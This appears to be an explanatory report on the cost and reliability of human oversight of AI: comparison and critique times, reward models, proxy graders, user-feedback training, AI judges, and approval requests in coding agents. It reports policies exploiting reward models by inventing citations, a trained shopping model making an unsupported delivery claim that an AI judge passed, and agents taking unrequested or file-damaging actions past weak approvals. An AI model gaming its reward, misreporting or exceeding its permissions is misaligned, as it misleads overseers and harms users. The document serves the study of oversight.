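An overseer who checks a 20-step argument one step at a time answers 20 questions instead of one, so the effort each answer takes matters more. The overseer has to read the material, judge it, and record the judgement through some interface.

### Measured times and prices

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports how long 21 people took to judge chatbot conversations, and how long they then spent explaining their judgements aloud. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives figures for a large set of comparisons used to train reward models, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives the price of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. *Memento No More* (2025) covers slower work, in which experts read an AI agent's failed attempts at a task and wrote hints to correct its mistakes.

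| Query | Year | Time or price per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two very short video clips | 2017 | 3–5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
| Hate-speech label for a comment | 2026 | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Judgement of a chatbot conversation | 2026 | 56–57 seconds | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| The same judgement with spoken reasons | 2026 | 5.5–6.1 minutes | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
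| Comparison of two chatbot replies | 2025 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes, $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison of two long replies to a hard request | 2025 | 7.0 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| The same comparison with liked and disliked words marked | 2025 | 7.6 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Written hint for an AI agent | 2025 | 19 minutes | *Memento No More* |

Comparisons alone take anywhere from a few seconds to seven minutes, so what people have to read can matter more than the kind of query. The reading also affects how much time an extra question adds. Marking words in long replies that people had already read added only 9% to the time. Giving reasons aloud took about five times as long as making the judgement, perhaps because people did it afterwards and had to go back over the conversation.

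Of the 19 minutes each hint took, the expert spent only two writing it and five finding the mistake. Most of the rest went on getting a language model to find other cases of the same mistake and checking the results. One hint covers every case of a mistake, so the 24 hints for a set of office tasks took only 7.6 hours. This estimate assumes the expert already knows the subject. A hint would cost $4.75 at $15 an hour and $47.50 at $150 an hour.

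The price of labels also includes fees on top of wages. In the TikTok project, the recruitment site's fee was about a quarter of the $416 paid for 5,000 labels.

A better interface can reduce how much overseers have to read. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, whose overseers ranked four to nine replies at a time. Someone who ranks nine replies reads nine texts, whereas showing all 36 pairs separately would put 72 texts on the screen. Another interface, DxHF, has a language model break two replies into claims and link the ones that correspond, so the overseer can see where the replies differ. The overseer can still open the full text, but anyone who doesn't relies on the language model not to drop or distort a claim.

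### A budget of 100 hours

If a developer can pay for 100 hours of an overseer's time, the overseer can make 3,000 comparisons at two minutes each or 600 corrections at ten minutes each. Corrections are therefore worth asking for only if the system learns at least five times as much from each one as from a comparison.

A correction may not need to give much information to meet this requirement. A comparison by someone who picks the reply they prefer 90% of the time gives at most 0.53 bits, so a correction would have to give about 2.7 bits, or five times as much. That is slightly more than an error-free choice among six equally likely edits gives. An overseer can make far more than six different edits, but many of the differences between them would be arbitrary choices of wording.

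Several things can change the ratio:

- If corrections require an expert who earns three times as much, each one has to teach 15 times as much.
- If 90 seconds of each comparison go on reading, an overseer who has just compared two replies could correct one of them in another 8.5 minutes. The correction then has to teach only about four times as much as another comparison.
- If the developer already has thousands of comparisons, the next one may teach very little, and a correction could be the better purchase even if it would have been a poor one at the start.

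Additions that take little time need to improve the feedback much less to be worth that time. Marked words have to make a comparison only 9% more useful, and the prices that Whitfill and Slocum asked people to give had to make one only 6–10% more useful. Spoken reasons would have to make a judgement about six times as useful.

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking words makes each training pair more than nine times cheaper, because one marked comparison produces an average of 10.4 pairs. But a language model writes most of the text in those pairs, and all the pairs from one comparison start from the same two replies, so the model being trained probably learns less from ten such pairs than from ten separate comparisons.

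A developer who uses INQUIRE to choose between kinds of query could replace its example costs with times measured in a short pilot study.

### Using each answer many times

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model to write short stories, using 64 stories in each training step. If a person took ten minutes to grade each story, grading the stories from 500 steps would take more than 5,000 hours.

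A reward model spreads the cost of human judgement over all the replies it scores. Suppose a developer pays $10,000 for 20,000 comparisons, trains a reward model on them, and uses it to score a million replies. The human judgement then costs one cent per reply, not counting computing. If the developer scores another million, that cost falls to half a cent per reply.

The saving lasts only while the reward model's scores stay accurate, and training pushes the policy to exploit any mistakes in them. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points for an invented citation that actually makes a reply 1 point worse. If 5% of replies contain one, the mistake raises the average score by 0.1. But the policy is rewarded for inventing citations, so it invents more of them. Once 90% of replies contain one, the mistake raises the average score by 1.8 points, while the replies are actually 0.9 points worse on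 average. The old comparisons can't correct this if they contain few invented citations.

The developer then needs new answers about the policy's current replies. If the first round uses 5,000 comparisons and each of ten later rounds needs 1,000 more, the total is 15,000, three times the initial number.

Ye and Benton found evidence that fresh answers are worth paying for. They trained the story-writing policy from scratch with reward models from different rounds of feedback. The first round's reward model, which had learned only from stories by the untrained policy, couldn't bring the policy up to full performance, but those from the next two rounds could.

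### Scarce experts and written feedback

Ye and Benton designed their method for subjects in which only a few experts can judge the work. They start with a *proxy*, a language model about as capable as the policy, which grades the policy's outputs in place of the expert. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy to get higher grades from the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's opinion of the outputs starts to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
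3. Have the expert criticize and score a sample of the latest outputs.
4. Use this feedback to update the proxy, then continue training.

The researchers tested two ways to update the proxy. One adds guidance, such as a rubric derived from the expert's criticism, to the proxy's instructions. The other trains the proxy on the criticism itself.

They used two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. As a benchmark, they trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each cheaper method achieved:

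| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without updates | 8% | 39% |
| Updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on criticism, smaller samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Training on criticism, largest sample | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Without updates, the policy began to exploit the proxy within a few hundred steps. Even the results in the first row depended partly on the expert, whose grades showed when to stop training. For experiment plans, updating the instructions gave no better results than those in the first row, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from training the proxy.

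The written criticism seems essential. When the researchers trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest run, the policy exploited it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on criticism without scores did as well as one trained on both.

These results are promising, but more capable Claude models played the human expert, and they can easily write a detailed criticism of every story. The savings also count only samples, not the time each one takes. If written criticism takes a person five times as long as a score, a tenfold saving in samples is only a twofold saving in time, and with a threefold saving in samples the person spends more time overall. The difference in time between criticizing and scoring would be smaller for long outputs, since the expert has to read them either way.

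The smallest training run for stories still needed critiques of 3,000 stories before the policy's training began. At ten minutes per story, that is 500 hours of an expert's time. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs.

### Signals from ordinary use

A system's users react to it without being paid, for example by buying what it recommends, asking for a shorter answer, or leaving. Zhang, Mao and colleagues used such reactions to train a version of Qwen3-8B on records from a shopping assistant on JD.com, a Chinese online shop (*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, 2026).

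The researchers first trained the model to put the product a customer had bought near the top of its recommendations. They then used customers' follow-up messages. If a customer asked for a jacket and later added that it had to arrive that day, the researchers showed the later message to a copy of the model. The copy used this message to assess each word of a new reply, and the original model learned to match that assessment without seeing the message.

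After both stages, the model put the purchased product first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. An AI judge found that it dealt with the customer's concern in 60% of cases, up from about 54%. Nearly all the improvement in ranking came from the purchases, and most of the improvement in replies came from the messages.

The researchers paid nobody to label the data, but the signals are incomplete. Only 8% of the 8,249 usable reactions were explicit criticisms of a reply, and another 24% were rejections with no reason given. The purchase data came only from sessions that ended in a sale, so they provide little information about customers who left without buying. A purchase also doesn't show that the customer was happy with the product a week later, and a system trained to increase purchases could learn to oversell.

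The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, interpreted the reactions and judged the results, and one of the paper's examples suggests why this is risky. A customer wanted an outfit delivered that day, and the assistant offered sets from several brands that would arrive the next day. The customer neither replied nor bought anything, which the researchers counted as a rejection. The trained model again recommended sets from two of those brands, but said they qualified for 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem as solved, although nothing in the example shows that the delivery claim was true.

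Follow-up messages such as "make it shorter" also answer derivative queries, without anyone having to ask them. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages to find a direction for each user. The method records the numbers inside a language model as it writes its first reply, and again as it writes a later reply after the user has asked for changes. It averages the difference over many conversations, then adds that average to the model's internal numbers when the same user asks something new. The model needs no further training.

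With the best settings, this raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 on new topics, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. But the 40 users were language models playing people with public LinkedIn profiles, and another language model judged which replies each would prefer. Much of the gain may also come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. In a check on five users, directions taken from other users scored only 32 to 72 points lower than the user's own, though these scores come from a separate test.

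Wang and colleagues recognize that a follow-up may be the next part of a task, in which case it isn't evidence that the previous reply was bad. They also warn that users may prefer flattery or unjustified confidence. Learning from ordinary use could therefore repeat the problem OpenAI had with thumbs-up ratings in 2025.

### Answers from AI models

Developers can also have a language model answer in place of people. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example for human annotation, and gives a price of $0.001 to $0.01 for a language model. In the TikTok project, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, while having people label 530 comments cost $44.

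At these prices, the developer can buy as many answers as it needs, but buying more doesn't remove an AI judge's biases, such as a preference for confident replies. When a policy trains against AI grades that nobody corrects, the results can be weak, as they were for Ye and Benton's proxy without updates.

Developers can instead send some queries to people and the rest to a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and an automated process used these to select from tens of millions more. Adding 12 million comparisons without this selection brought almost no improvement. The paper attributes most of the gains to human effort, although the largest improvement came in the automated stage. The two contributions are hard to separate because the automated stage depended on the human one.

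Which queries a developer sends to people also matters. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, and a language model can answer each for 0.1 cents and a person for 50 cents. The model has low confidence in its answers to 1,000 of them and gets 40% of those wrong, while people get 10% of the same 1,000 wrong. The model has high confidence in its answers to the other 9,000 and gets 10% of those wrong.

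| Who answers | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | $10 | 1,300 |
| Language model, with people answering the 1,000 it is unsure about | $510 | 1,000 |

The extra $500 removes 300 mistakes but leaves the 900 that the language model made confidently. If those 900 share a cause, such as a preference for long replies, they could do more harm than the 300 that people corrected. So the developer should also send people a random sample of the confident answers. A sample of 200 would cost $100 and should contain about 20 mistakes, which may be enough to reveal a common pattern.

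### Requests for approval

Some AI agents ask for permission before actions such as deleting a file or running a command. Each request takes only a few seconds to answer, but an agent can make hundreds in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of commands were harmful, so the high rate doesn't prove that users approve without thinking. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to say no to some kinds of question.

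Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

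Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it works only for mistakes they can notice and stop before the damage is done.

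*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents, and approval requests that didn't explain what a command would do contributed to 31. For instance, a person who is asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't tell from the command what the script contains.

Asking less often can backfire, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

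The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once setup was counted. About 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with about 40% when people reviewed each action individually. Most people put off the decision by choosing "ask", which made up 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Fatigue alone can't explain this, since the group with fewer approval requests approved more of these actions. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

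Approvals are also poor training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, which is a problem for systems that use past approvals to predict future ones. An agent trained on these approvals could act as if its users were happy with almost everything it did. Even if users considered every request carefully, an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time would carry at most 0.19 bits of information. A verdict on a plan, which users reject 39% of the time, can carry up to 0.96 bits, so a developer could learn as much from one plan as from five permission requests.
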